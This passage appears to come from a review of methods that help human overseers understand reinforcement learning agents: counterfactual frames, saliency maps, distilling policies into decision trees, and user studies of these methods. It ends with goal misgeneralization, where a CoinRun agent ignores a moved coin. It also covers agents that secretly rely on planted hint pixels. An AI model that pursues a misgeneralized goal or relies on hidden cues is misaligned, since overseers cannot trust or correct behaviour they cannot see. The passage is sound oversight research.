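The second question is easy to explore if the state is a short list of numbers, such as a worker's distance. Many agents see images, so the answer must be a new image that differs as little as possible from the original but leads the agent to act differently. Researchers call this a counterfactual state. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, produce one for Atari games in four steps:

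1. Train one network to compress each frame while leaving out anything that reveals the agent's action.
2. Train a second network to rebuild the frame from this compressed version and the agent's action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities to fill in what is missing.
3. Take z₀, a compact code for the agent's internal representation of the frame. Search for a code z close to it that makes the alternative action a′ more likely, by minimizing ‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′)), where π(z, a′) is the probability of that action.
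4. Give the new action probabilities to the second network, which draws the altered frame.

In one Space Invaders frame, the agent moved left and fired. In an altered version of that frame with an enemy missing, it would have moved right.

To find out whether such images expose a fault, the team trained a second Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. It scored almost as well as the normal agent. Sixty people watched a video of each agent and said which one was malfunctioning and what it couldn't see. They then studied ten frames for each agent and answered again. Half the participants saw generated frames, while the other half saw the most similar real frames in which the agent had acted differently, taken from 25 million frames of play.

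| | Right agent, before | Right agent, after | Also named the fault, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Similar real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody had named the fault from the videos alone. In the generated frames, the faulty agent's ship never moved because its position had no influence on that agent, and this was the clue to the fault. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, which hid the clue. The drop from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the real frames helped.

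This is among the strongest results for fault detection in the field. However, Olson and colleagues used a different setting for the faulty agent, chosen to make the changes in its frames easier to see. An overseer who doesn't know which agent is faulty can't choose a setting this way. Participants also knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty, and they chose the fault from a list of four objects.

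### Describing an agent's strategy

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) use a simpler method that needs no access to the agent's network. They sort recorded frames by the action the agent took, then train an image generator to turn frames from one group into frames from another, much as others have turned pictures of horses into zebras. To turn a "left" frame into a "right" frame, the generator might remove the ghost that blocks the way.

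In a test of the new method, participants saw five moments of play from each of three Pac-Man agents, which pursued blue ghosts, pursued power pills or avoided ghosts. They selected the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and earned one point for each agent they described correctly, for a maximum of three. The average score was 0.80 without altered frames, 1.18 with frames from Olson and colleagues' method and 1.65 with frames from the new method, which was significantly higher than both other scores.

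However, the researchers excluded people who never looked at the altered frames, a rule that couldn't apply to the group that had none. All 30 people in that group stayed in the analysis, compared with 23 of 30 for the new method. Removing inattentive people from only some groups may have exaggerated the method's benefit.

Understanding the strategies better did not help people choose the agent that would score more points or survive longer. The three groups did about equally well. Huber and colleagues suggest that people also needed to know more about the game. Many assume the longest-surviving agent will score most, even though an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts. A warehouse supervisor could likewise notice correctly that one robot is more cautious but misjudge how its caution affects deliveries.

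### Showing the world the agent expected

A third method produced the pictures that helped people diagnose failures in the coffee experiment. Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will look like after an action. Singh and colleagues trained a second such network on the same recordings played backwards. This reverse world model takes the outcome the user wanted and the action that should have led to it, and generates the scene that should have come before. If someone has moved the microwave, the picture shows it in its old place.

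The benefit of the pictures depended on what had changed. When the experimenters had moved an essential object, 86% of people with the pictures found the cause, compared with 33% of those without. When they had removed an object that the recipe didn't need, the figures were only 27% and 3%. People may not suspect an irrelevant object, and the pictures did not fully overcome this.

The agents in this study were deliberately brittle. They had trained in a kitchen that never changed, so the expected scene was the old kitchen. An agent that has trained in thousands of kitchens has no single expected scene, and the reverse model might generate a plausible one that differs from the real scene in several ways. The reverse model also predicts what would normally come before an outcome, and the policy might not choose the desired action in that scene. Running the policy on the generated scene would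 check this.

### Scenes that mislead

That check would catch many errors in the other methods too. Huber and colleagues applied it by feeding their generated frames back to the agents, and found that only 46% to 70% produced the intended action, depending on the agent. With the older method of Olson and colleagues, the range was 17% to 28%. So most of the older method's frames would wrongly answer the question "what would have made it act differently?", although frames of this kind had helped people find the blind agent. An overseer's software should discard any frame that fails the check.

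A generated scene can change the agent's action and still be impossible. In the submarine game Seaquest, Olson and colleagues' generator once drew two submarines for the player, who only has one. Small objects such as shots sometimes vanished. Thirty people rated how real Space Invaders frames looked on a scale from 1 to 6, giving generated frames an average of 4.00 and real ones 4.97. A missing shot hardly matters to someone looking for a blind agent, but a generator used in a warehouse might leave out a worker's foot.

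Neural networks also sometimes change their output because of changes people can't see, so the smallest change that works may explain nothing. Olson and colleagues therefore displayed a third image that highlighted the differences, and many participants relied on it more than on the altered frame. People don't always prefer the smallest change, either. In a pilot study of 20 people for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), participants' preferred explanations matched the closest change in only 64% of cases. That study concerned classifiers, and nobody seems to have repeated it for policies.

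A scene may look similar to the present one but be impossible to reach. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) describes an agent that can open a door with a red or a blue key. One explanation might be that the agent would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key first, but an agent that always prefers the blue key would never do that. The method searches forward from the present state and favors scenes that the agent can reach in few steps, by actions it is likely to take, and in which it reliably chooses the alternative action. In a user study, these explanations helped people understand and predict an agent better than those from GANterfactual-RL did. The search needs a simulator, and Gajcin and Dusparic tried it only in two small grid worlds.

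Small test environments are typical. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual methods to policies only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. The highway and StarCraft studies used somewhat richer environments, but these were still much simpler than a real warehouse.

### Futures that depend on the simulator

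A real robot can't go back and try the other action, so every alternative future comes from a simulator or a learned model. If the simulated workers always step aside, a faulty robot will never hit one in the simulation, and the supervisor will see two harmless futures. Alternative actions also tend to take the agent to states it seldom visits, where a learned model has had the least data. Singh and colleagues warn that world models can forget parts of the environment that matter little to the agent's policy, which may be the parts an overseer asks about.

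Learned simulators are improving. *Look Back* (November 2026) describes using only recorded play to turn a video-generating model of Chrome's dinosaur game into a simulator of alternative outcomes. The simulator was meant for training agents, and the game is much easier to model than a warehouse full of people.

Because chance affects the outcome, the supervisor may want to know either what would have happened on that occasion, with the worker taking exactly the same steps, or what would usually happen at such a crossing. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, calculate both. They look for a change to the agent's recent actions that would have prevented a failure under the original conditions. They then replay it under many others to see how often it works, since a change that works only in the original conditions is little help in deciding what to do next time. For a dead plant on a simulated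 farm, they would check whether more water would have saved it in that week's sunshine and also in other weather.

### Whose alternative?

COViz compares the chosen action with the second-best one unless the user changes the setting. At the crossing, the sound robot's second-best action is to detour, with a Q-value of 6.0. The supervisor who asked why it didn't go straight would see one video of the robot waiting and one of it detouring. Olson and colleagues chose the action that changed their internal code most, because many alternatives produced no visible change and they thought users would need guidance. This may give clearer pictures, but it may also not answer the overseer's question.

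Even the right action may be too short to change the outcome. If the simulator forces the robot to go straight for a tenth of a second, the robot will then stop for the worker anyway, and the two futures will look alike. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. Someone must then decide how long the sequence should be. For the crossing, it should last until the robot reaches the other side.

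Sometimes the overseer has no alternative in mind and only wants to know how to avoid an accident. ACTER searches for several options, because one driver may prefer to slow down and another to change lanes. It favors small, recent changes, since it is useless to learn that a car would not have crashed if it had never moved. It also rules out impossible actions. For example, if another vehicle was in the left lane, the car could not have moved there, but it might have been able to move right.

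Other questions concern a whole style of behavior. *TalkToAgent* lets users describe one in plain language, or ask how a simple on-off rule would have performed instead of the agent. A language model turns the request into numerical adjustments or program code, and the system simulates the result. A supervisor could ask what would have happened last night if the robot had driven more carefully. "Carefully" could mean a lower speed or a greater distance from people, so the supervisor should see how the language model translated the request before relying on the answer.

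## Checking which inputs the agent relies on

Someone had to think of testing the painted line to find out that it didn't affect the sound robot's choice. To make a saliency map, software tests the whole camera image instead. It hides or blurs one small patch at a time, measures how much the agent's output changes, and colors the patches where the change was largest.

### Scoring each patch

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a version that later researchers often use as a baseline:

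1. Take a frame I and blur a small circle in it to get I′. Blurring makes the position of an object uncertain without adding anything new, whereas a gray square might look like an object.
2. Give both frames to the agent and record u, its list of preferences for the possible actions before it converts them to probabilities.
3. Square the change in each preference, add up the squares and halve the total: S = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖².
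4. Repeat this across the frame at every fifth pixel, then lay the scores over the image as a color.

A second map shows how much each blur changes the agent's estimate of how good the situation is.

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) hide whole objects instead of patches. An object's score is the chosen action's Q-value with the object visible minus the Q-value with the object painted over. A positive score means that the agent predicts more reward from that action when the object is visible.

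### Keeping the map to the chosen action

Both scores can highlight inputs that did not affect the choice. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess position in which White traps two black pieces with a bishop. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, so both methods mark the queen as important, although it plays no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, so the pawn is highlighted too.

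Their correction, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), combines two quantities. The first is the drop in the chosen action's share of the total when something is hidden. If s is the original state, s′ the altered one and â the chosen action, then

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Hiding the queen hurts all moves about equally, so Δp stays close to zero. The second quantity, K, is 1/(1 + D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the other actions have shifted relative to each other. Hiding the pawn shifts them a lot, which makes K small. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

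S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Here are all three scores for the sound robot waiting at the crossing. The first score uses Q-values instead of preferences. Suppose that hiding the worker gives the same Q-values as the open aisle, and that hiding the battery reading lowers every Q-value by 2.

| Hidden input | Wait | Go straight | Detour | Change over all actions | Change for waiting | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
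| Nothing | 7.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | – | – | – |
| Worker | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 20.5 | −1.0 | 0.43 |
| Battery reading | 5.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Painted line | 7.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Measured by the size of the change for waiting, the battery matters twice as much as the worker, although only the worker affects what the robot does. SARFA gets this right. However, hiding the worker also lifts going straight above detouring, which reduces K to 0.38 and lowers the worker's score, even though that shift helps explain to a supervisor why the robot didn't go straight.

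For the faulty copy, which goes straight, the worker's SARFA score is 0.08. The map would be almost dark where the worker stands, so the supervisor would have to notice a missing highlight. People who looked at critical states in Pong were bad at noticing such omissions.

### The agent that copied its moves from the screen

The best-known success of saliency maps is more than eight years old. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in several Atari games. The pixels encoded the move an expert agent would probably make for one set of agents, and were random for the control agents. Both sets learned to imitate the expert and scored at least as well as human players. The researchers couldn't tell the two sets apart by watching them play.

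They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. When asked which agent had the more robust strategy, 15 students chose the one that relied on the hints and 11 chose the control agent. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 8 chose the agent that relied on the hints and 18 chose the control agent. Five students couldn't tell each time. With the maps, 21 students also named the hint pixels as the main source of information for the agent that relied on them.

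No group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the change could have come from a second viewing. But students who changed their minds generally said it was because the first agent relied on "the green dots", so the maps probably caused most of the change.

The planted cue made this an unusually favorable case for the method. It was visible, separate from the game, and useless to any sensible player, so a bright patch there almost certainly meant that the agent was relying on it. At the warehouse crossing, the worker may be standing on the painted line. A blur that covers one will cover much of the other, so an overseer can't tell from a bright patch which of them makes the robot stop. Many faults also occur even when the agent relies on the right object. For example, a robot that recognizes workers but misjudges their speed would still have a reasonable map.

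### Maps in other tests with people

Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people to predict Ms. Pac-Man's next move in ten clips. After each clip, half of them saw three screenshots and the other half saw object saliency maps of the same moments. The screenshot group was right 56.5% of the time and the map group 58.0%, which is not a significant difference. The maps helped in one clip where the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected it to go left, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would keep going down. In another clip, the screenshot group did better. The maps left out the walls of the maze and didn't clearly identify the objects, so showing them alongside the screenshots would have been a fairer test.

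Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, with or without a map meant to show which pieces mattered to the move chosen by Stockfish, a strong chess program. Players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with a SARFA map, 41% with a map made by Greydanus's method, and 25% with one made by Iyer's. Puri and colleagues write that Iyer's maps were marginally better than none, which contradicts their figures. The results suggest that a misleading map can be worse than none. They don't show that players understood how Stockfish chooses, because a good map of the right move is a hint to the solution.

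In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested whether saliency maps add anything to a policy summary. They trained three Pac-Man agents. One had the normal reward, one earned points only for power pills, and one lost 100 extra points when a ghost caught it. Each of 133 participants saw either random clips or clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without a saliency map laid over the video. Participants selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right choices and losing them for wrong ones. They also chose the better player from each pair of agents, a task they could get right half the time by guessing.

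| Clips | Saliency map | Better agent chosen | Average object score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | no | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | yes | 71% | 2.55 |

The choice of clips made more difference than the maps. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved the object scores with and without maps, and the choice of agent when there were no maps. Adding maps had no significant effect on either task. With random clips, the maps may have made the object scores worse, but the researchers seem to have tested only for improvement, so their analysis couldn't have confirmed a decline.

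People who saw maps with the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.088). They more often realized that the agents relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man. Most participants with maps never mentioned them when explaining their answers. One didn't know whether it was better for an agent to "look" around the whole board or to concentrate on a small part of it, and a map can't show which is better. Huber and colleagues also suspect that moving highlights are hard to follow in a video, so an overseer may do better with still frames from a few well-chosen moments.

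### Claims drawn from maps

Experts also draw conclusions from saliency maps that the maps cannot support. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation for its behavior. Only 3 came with any further evidence. Some claims, such as that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, were impossible to test.

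Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own by changing the games themselves instead of blurring pixels.

**Tunnels in Breakout.** Good players dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces behind the wall. The map often highlights the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when someone shifts the bricks sideways. Instead, the highlight faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

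In the maps for Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. The team froze the score, made it count down, reset it occasionally or replaced it with random numbers. The agent then earned less reward, usually because it died early. The size of the loss depended on the change, but the score's brightness hardly varied. The map correctly showed that the agent relied on the score, but not how much harm a change would do.

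**Enemies in Amidar.** Measurements over 1,000 frames did not show enemies getting brighter as they came closer, and moving them closer or farther away had almost no effect on their brightness. They had only seemed to light up as they approached, an illusion people easily form when watching a video. A real pattern would suggest that the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger.

The Breakout test measured whether the highlight moved but didn't measure whether the agent aimed at the new tunnel. So although the test shows that the highlight was poor evidence of aiming, the agent might still have aimed there. An overseer should measure behavior directly wherever possible.

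Greydanus and colleagues provide a good example of using a map to decide what to investigate. Their Ms. Pac-Man agents played badly, and the maps were dark over the ghosts, so the team checked the reward function and found that the agents received no penalty when a ghost caught them. The evidence came from the reward function, but the team might not have checked it without the maps.

### Whether the map reflects the agent

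A map can also misrepresent the network it describes. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on 1,000 states from each of four games. One test replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the layer that produces the action values. A faithful map should change completely. Greydanus's maps changed little when the last layer became random, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action. Scoring only the chosen action largely fixed this, which supports Puri and colleagues' criticism.

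In the other test, they started from a fully obscured frame and uncovered about 1% of it at a time, beginning with the pixels the map ranked highest. If the map is right, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. SARFA did best in three of the four games when black pixels covered the frame. When random noise covered it, every method did poorly at first, and in two games randomly generated maps did better than all of them. Changing the way SARFA hides pixels improved its results with noise but made them much worse with black. So a map partly reflects how its designers chose to hide pixels, and an overseer should distrust any highlight that disappears when the software uses a blur instead of a black square.

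Puri and colleagues list further limits. Removing objects can't show that an empty space mattered, such as the clear aisle that makes a detour possible. It can also create impossible scenes, such as Pong without a paddle. Hiding one input at a time misses inputs that back each other up. If the robot waits when either its camera or its laser scanner detects a worker, hiding just one of them changes nothing, so both score zero.

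### Shapley values and recent studies

Shapley values, which come from game theory, give credit to inputs that back each other up. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes when the inputs are added one at a time, in every possible order. In the example, whichever sensor is added first makes the robot wait and the second changes nothing, so each gets half the credit. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) extends the idea to an agent's behavior, the outcomes of that behavior and the agent's predictions. To avoid impossible scenes, this line of work fills in a hidden input with values the agent would meet in practice, given the inputs it can still see.

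The number of input combinations doubles with every added input, so calculating Shapley values exactly on raw pixels is infeasible. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) first compresses each set of game frames into 16 numbers, which leaves 65,536 combinations. But a supervisor who learns that "feature 7" made the robot wait still has to find out what feature 7 represents. Participants in the paper's user study had to work out the agent's next action from a simplified, readable copy of its policy, so the study tested that copy and not the Shapley values.

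There is therefore little recent evidence on whether people can use such attributions. In Towers and colleagues' goal-identification study, people did no better than guessing with SARFA saliency maps, so the correction doesn't make a map informative about goals. An overseer can most safely use a map to decide what to test next.

### From a map to a test

Suppose the map of the sound robot at the crossing is bright around the worker's feet, where the painted line also runs.

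1. **Write down a claim that could be wrong.** Atrey and colleagues recommend naming the bright object, what the agent has supposedly learned and the behavior that results. For example, the worker is bright, so the robot has learned to detect people, and it therefore waits for them.
2. **List the rival explanations and what each predicts.** The robot may respond to the line, or only to a worker and a line together.
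3. **Change the scene, not the pixels.** Remove the worker and the line separately and together, and keep everything else the same, including the robot's speed and the lighting.
4. **Record what the robot does.** Another map would show only whether the highlight moved.

| Scene | If it responds to workers | If it responds to the line | If it needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker and line | waits | waits | waits |
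| Worker, no line | waits | goes | goes |
| Line, no worker | goes | waits | goes |
| Neither | goes | goes | goes |

The second row matters most for safety because, under two of the three explanations, the robot will drive at a worker once the paint wears off. One run isn't enough to test this, but if the robot waits in 60 out of 60 independent runs of that scene, the supervisor can be about 95% confident that it would keep driving less than 5% of the time in the same conditions. On a real floor, the supervisor should replace the worker with a dummy, after checking that the robot treats it like a person. If the agent has a memory, the supervisor should reset it before each run, because earlier runs may otherwise influence later ones.

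It is also worth changing a few things that are dark on the map but ought to matter, such as a second worker approaching from the side. If the robot ignores that worker, it has a fault that testing only the bright patches would have missed.

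## Rewriting the policy in a form people can read

Changing one scene at a time answers only the questions that the supervisor thinks to ask. If someone could rewrite the warehouse robot's network as a short set of instructions, the supervisor could simply look up what it does near workers. For the sound robot, a decision tree might be:

- Is a worker within 5 meters? If so, wait.
- If not, is the robot at the dock? If so, dock.
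- Otherwise, go straight.

A program can also do calculations, such as working out whether the robot will clear the crossing before the worker gets there. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) search for a readable program that behaves much like a trained network. Some of their programs drove a simulated racing car more smoothly than the networks did, and performed better in settings that were not part of the training.

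Logical rules can cover a whole trajectory, such as "whenever a worker comes within 5 meters, stand still until the worker has moved away". Such a rule limits what the robot may do but doesn't fully determine its actions, so many different policies could satisfy it.

Designers can train a readable policy from the start or copy a trained network into a readable form. Saulières counts 34 works on copying, half of which use decision trees.

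### How VIPER grows a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that copies a network into a decision tree:

1. **Run a policy.** The network controls the agent in the first round, and the newest tree controls it in every later round. For the Atari game Pong, the team used 80 rounds of 10 games.
2. **Label the states.** For every state the agent visits, record the action the network would take there, and add the results to those of earlier rounds.
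3. **Weight the states.** Calculate how much a wrong action could cost, w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the value of the network's own choice. Then draw a training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights.
4. **Fit a tree.** A standard algorithm, CART, repeatedly picks the test that best separates the actions.
5. **Repeat**, and finally keep the tree that performs best in validation.

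It helps to let the tree drive because its mistakes take the robot to new places. A tree that drives past the dock ends up in a distant aisle with an almost empty battery, and it needs to learn what the network would do there. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) found that copies trained only on the network's own runs generally did worse than copies trained this way.

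For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the weight is the same as the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS. Suppose the sound robot visits 1,000 states and the tree may contain only one test:

| Situation | States | Robot's action | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open aisle | 900 | go straight | 1.0 | 900 |
| Crossing, worker nearby | 45 | wait | 4.5 | 202.5 |
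| Charging dock | 55 | dock | 3.0 | 165 |

Without weights, the best single test is whether the robot is at the dock. A tree with that test agrees with the robot in 95.5% of states but drives at every worker. With weights, the crossings count for more than the dock, so the tree tests for workers instead. It agrees with the robot in only 94.5% of states and leaves the dock without charging, but it stops for people. Adding a second test would correct the charging error.

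The tree for the faulty copy of the robot needs only the dock test, because that copy goes straight everywhere else. HIGHLIGHTS missed the fault because of the copy's low weight for crossings, but a tree has to give an action for every state. The supervisor would read "at the dock, dock; otherwise, go straight" and could see that the rule doesn't mention workers.

### Agreement and performance

Researchers often report the share of steps on which the copy, here a tree, chooses the same action as the original network. Even when this share is high, most episodes can contain a disagreement, because a policy makes many decisions in a row. If the tree matches the network on 97% of steps and errors are independent, the chance that it matches throughout a 50-step episode is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. To match throughout 90% of episodes under the same assumption, it would need to agree on about 99.8%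 of steps.

In practice, errors tend to cluster. If the 3% of decisions on which the tree and the network disagree are all crossings with workers, the tree may be wrong all day even if it is perfect on a quiet night. An overseer who reads the tree while the network drives the robot may then be reading a different policy from the one the robot follows. Designers should therefore report agreement separately for each kind of situation that matters.

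They should also report how a trivial copy would score. In the example, "always go straight" scores 90%. Two of the Atari agents that Qian and colleagues copied took the same action throughout the recorded games, so a tree with no tests matched them perfectly.

A copy's performance is how much reward it earns when it controls the agent, and this can differ sharply from its agreement. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an invented corridor in which one policy differs from the best policy at a single step and earns nothing, while another differs at nearly every step and earns almost the maximum. Qian and colleagues found a real case when they copied an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. A decision tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% as much reward. A set of weighted sums, one for each action, agreed in 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% as much, so anyone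 who used this copy to judge the agent would have greatly overestimated the agent's performance.

### Running the tree instead of the network

If the tree performs well enough, the company can put it in charge of the robot and retire the network. Agreement then no longer matters, because the supervisor is reading the policy that actually runs. The cost depends on the task, as the results for three of Bastani and colleagues' trees show:

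| Task | Size of tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Making a simulated "half-cheetah" run | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The largest tree loses only about 4% of the score, but nobody could read all of it. Even the Pong tree has 385 leaves. Following a single decision is much easier because it involves only one chain of tests. A smaller tree may also be good enough, since one with 127 nodes scored 20 in Pong. Without VIPER's weights, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to get a perfect score.

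Kohler and colleagues made about 40,000 small copies of trained networks, including trees, formulas and very small networks. The copies almost always matched the originals on simple control tasks, but on average they did worse on simulated robots and Atari games. None reached the target score in Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers. The best form varied by task. A small network offered the best balance of size and score for landing a spacecraft, while a tree did for Pong.

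*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that VIPER's trees aren't necessarily the smallest possible for their performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that no copying method can do much when a tree is a poor fit for the network's behavior. Silva, Killian and colleagues avoid the network by training a tree directly (*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). During training, however, their tree blends all its branches and each test mixes several inputs. To make it readable, they keep only the most heavily weighted input in each test. That can change the policy, so designers must measure the final version's performance.

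A readable tree also needs readable inputs. The Pong tree uses the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not the pixels on the screen. A warehouse tree that tests whether "a worker is within 5 meters" relies on other software, probably another neural network, to find workers in the camera image. If that software misses a crouching worker, the robot will go straight even though the tree is correct.

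The company should deploy the tree only if it performs acceptably in the situations that matter, including rare ones, and its inputs are reliable. If the network still controls the decisions, the tree is only a source of predictions to test on the network.

### Measuring readability without people

Kohler and colleagues propose two measures of readability that a computer can calculate. They write every policy as plain Python code, one simple operation after another. They use the time the code takes to choose an action to estimate the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees were easier to read than small networks when measured by time. But networks could be easier than trees with a similar number of parameters when measured by size, because a tree contains many paths even though it uses only one for each decision.

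This is a quick way to compare thousands of policies, and the distinction between reading one decision and reading the whole policy is useful. But neither measure changes if someone replaces "distance to worker" with an unexplained "feature 7". The measures can rule out policies that are too long to read, but people may still not understand the short ones.

### Reading a tree to predict an action

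In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021) asked 231 people to predict a simulated highway car's next actions in four clips. Participants then made four more predictions with the car's policy in front of them, shown as a tree, a program, ordinary text or simplified text.

People with the tree got significantly more of the last four predictions right than people with either kind of text, by an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 questions. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and those with little background in computing also predicted better with it. One participant said the program made them "second guess" their first answer. A company should therefore test a format on its own supervisors instead of assuming that a tree will suit them.

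These trees were at most four levels deep, and they were the car's actual policy rather than an approximation of it. The study also had no group that made the last four predictions without an explanation, so it allows a comparison of formats but can't separate the benefit of any format from the effect of practice.

Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree copied from a Ms. Pac-Man agent. Each person worked out the tree's action in four situations and then rated their trust in it. The paper charts the answers and ratings but gives no accuracy figure, and the study had no comparison group. The questions are also hard to reconcile with the published tree, because they give values for features 2, 4 and 12 but the tree tests feature 13 first. The published tree is only three levels deep, whereas the team calculated agreement and return with the full version. The study therefore provides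 little evidence that people can understand such a copy, and none about whether they can predict the original agent.

### Judging whether rules guarantee success

Following a tree to one action is fairly mechanical, but an overseer who has to approve a policy must judge everything it could do. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this kind of judgment with signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must happen and when. Researchers often describe such rules as easy for people to interpret. *STL* found 25 papers that made this kind of claim, none of which had tested it on people other than the authors.

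Their 62 participants included members of the public and specialists in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each saw 30 small maps of a capture-the-flag game, each with a set of rules for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey them. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with 33% for random guessing.

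Whether people saw the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees made no significant difference to their accuracy, although they tended to prefer the text. The length and complexity of the rules had no significant effect either, but the longest set had only 49 symbols.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied widely even among the 13 most familiar.

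People's confidence was almost no help in spotting their mistakes, because they were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 people most familiar with formal methods were highly confident either way.

Participants also tended to make the more dangerous kind of error. They usually recognized rules that guaranteed a win, but when the rules allowed a loss, they missed this more often than they caught it. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A warehouse supervisor who did the same would imagine the robot waiting at a crossing and approve rules that also let it drive on.

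*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study with 55 people, tested whether drawing example routes would prevent this. Two groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed a set of rules before approving it, or one losing route that obeyed it before rejecting it. One of these groups also had software that checked whether each route followed the rules. Average accuracy across the study was 65%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. Neither drawing group differed significantly from a group that drew nothing.

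The scoring put the group with the software at a disadvantage, because it counted a question as wrong if someone gave up on drawing a route and guessed. The exercise may also have been badly matched to the problem, since rules that allow a loss can easily also allow three wins. Requiring people to search for a losing route before they approve anything would be a more direct remedy.

### Letting software search for the exception

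Software can do that search, and a readable policy makes it much faster. Bastani and colleagues copied a network that played a simplified version of Pong into a tree with 31 nodes. The tree played perfectly in 50 test games. They used a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy given equations and conditions, to search for a starting position from which the tree would lose. The solver found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball.

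The team added one test to the top of the tree, and the solver then proved that the new version never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. The original network did not have this fault, so copying had introduced it, but the team could not tell whether the network had other faults. Both are reasons to deploy the repaired tree itself rather than use it as evidence that the network is sound.

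The proof relied on an exact model of how the ball moves, and no such model exists for people in a warehouse. Software can still check requirements that don't need one, for example by searching every branch of the robot's tree for a case in which it goes straight with a worker less than 5 meters away. But a robot whose tree passes that check could still hit a worker who was 6 meters away and running. Someone has to choose the requirements, and Kohler and colleagues call covering every risk an open problem.

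## Testing behavior in situations the agent has not met

Software can search every branch of a small decision tree for an unsafe action. Large networks are much harder to search, so an overseer usually has to run one in a new situation to learn what it does. Recordings from training may not help. If workers in the training simulator crossed a robot's path only at painted lines, every clip of the robot waiting for a worker also shows it waiting at a line, so the clips can't show whether it stops for the worker or the line. The first worker to cross somewhere else creates a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use.

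### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The training levels varied a lot, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to finish these levels competently, but when the team put the coin in random places, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

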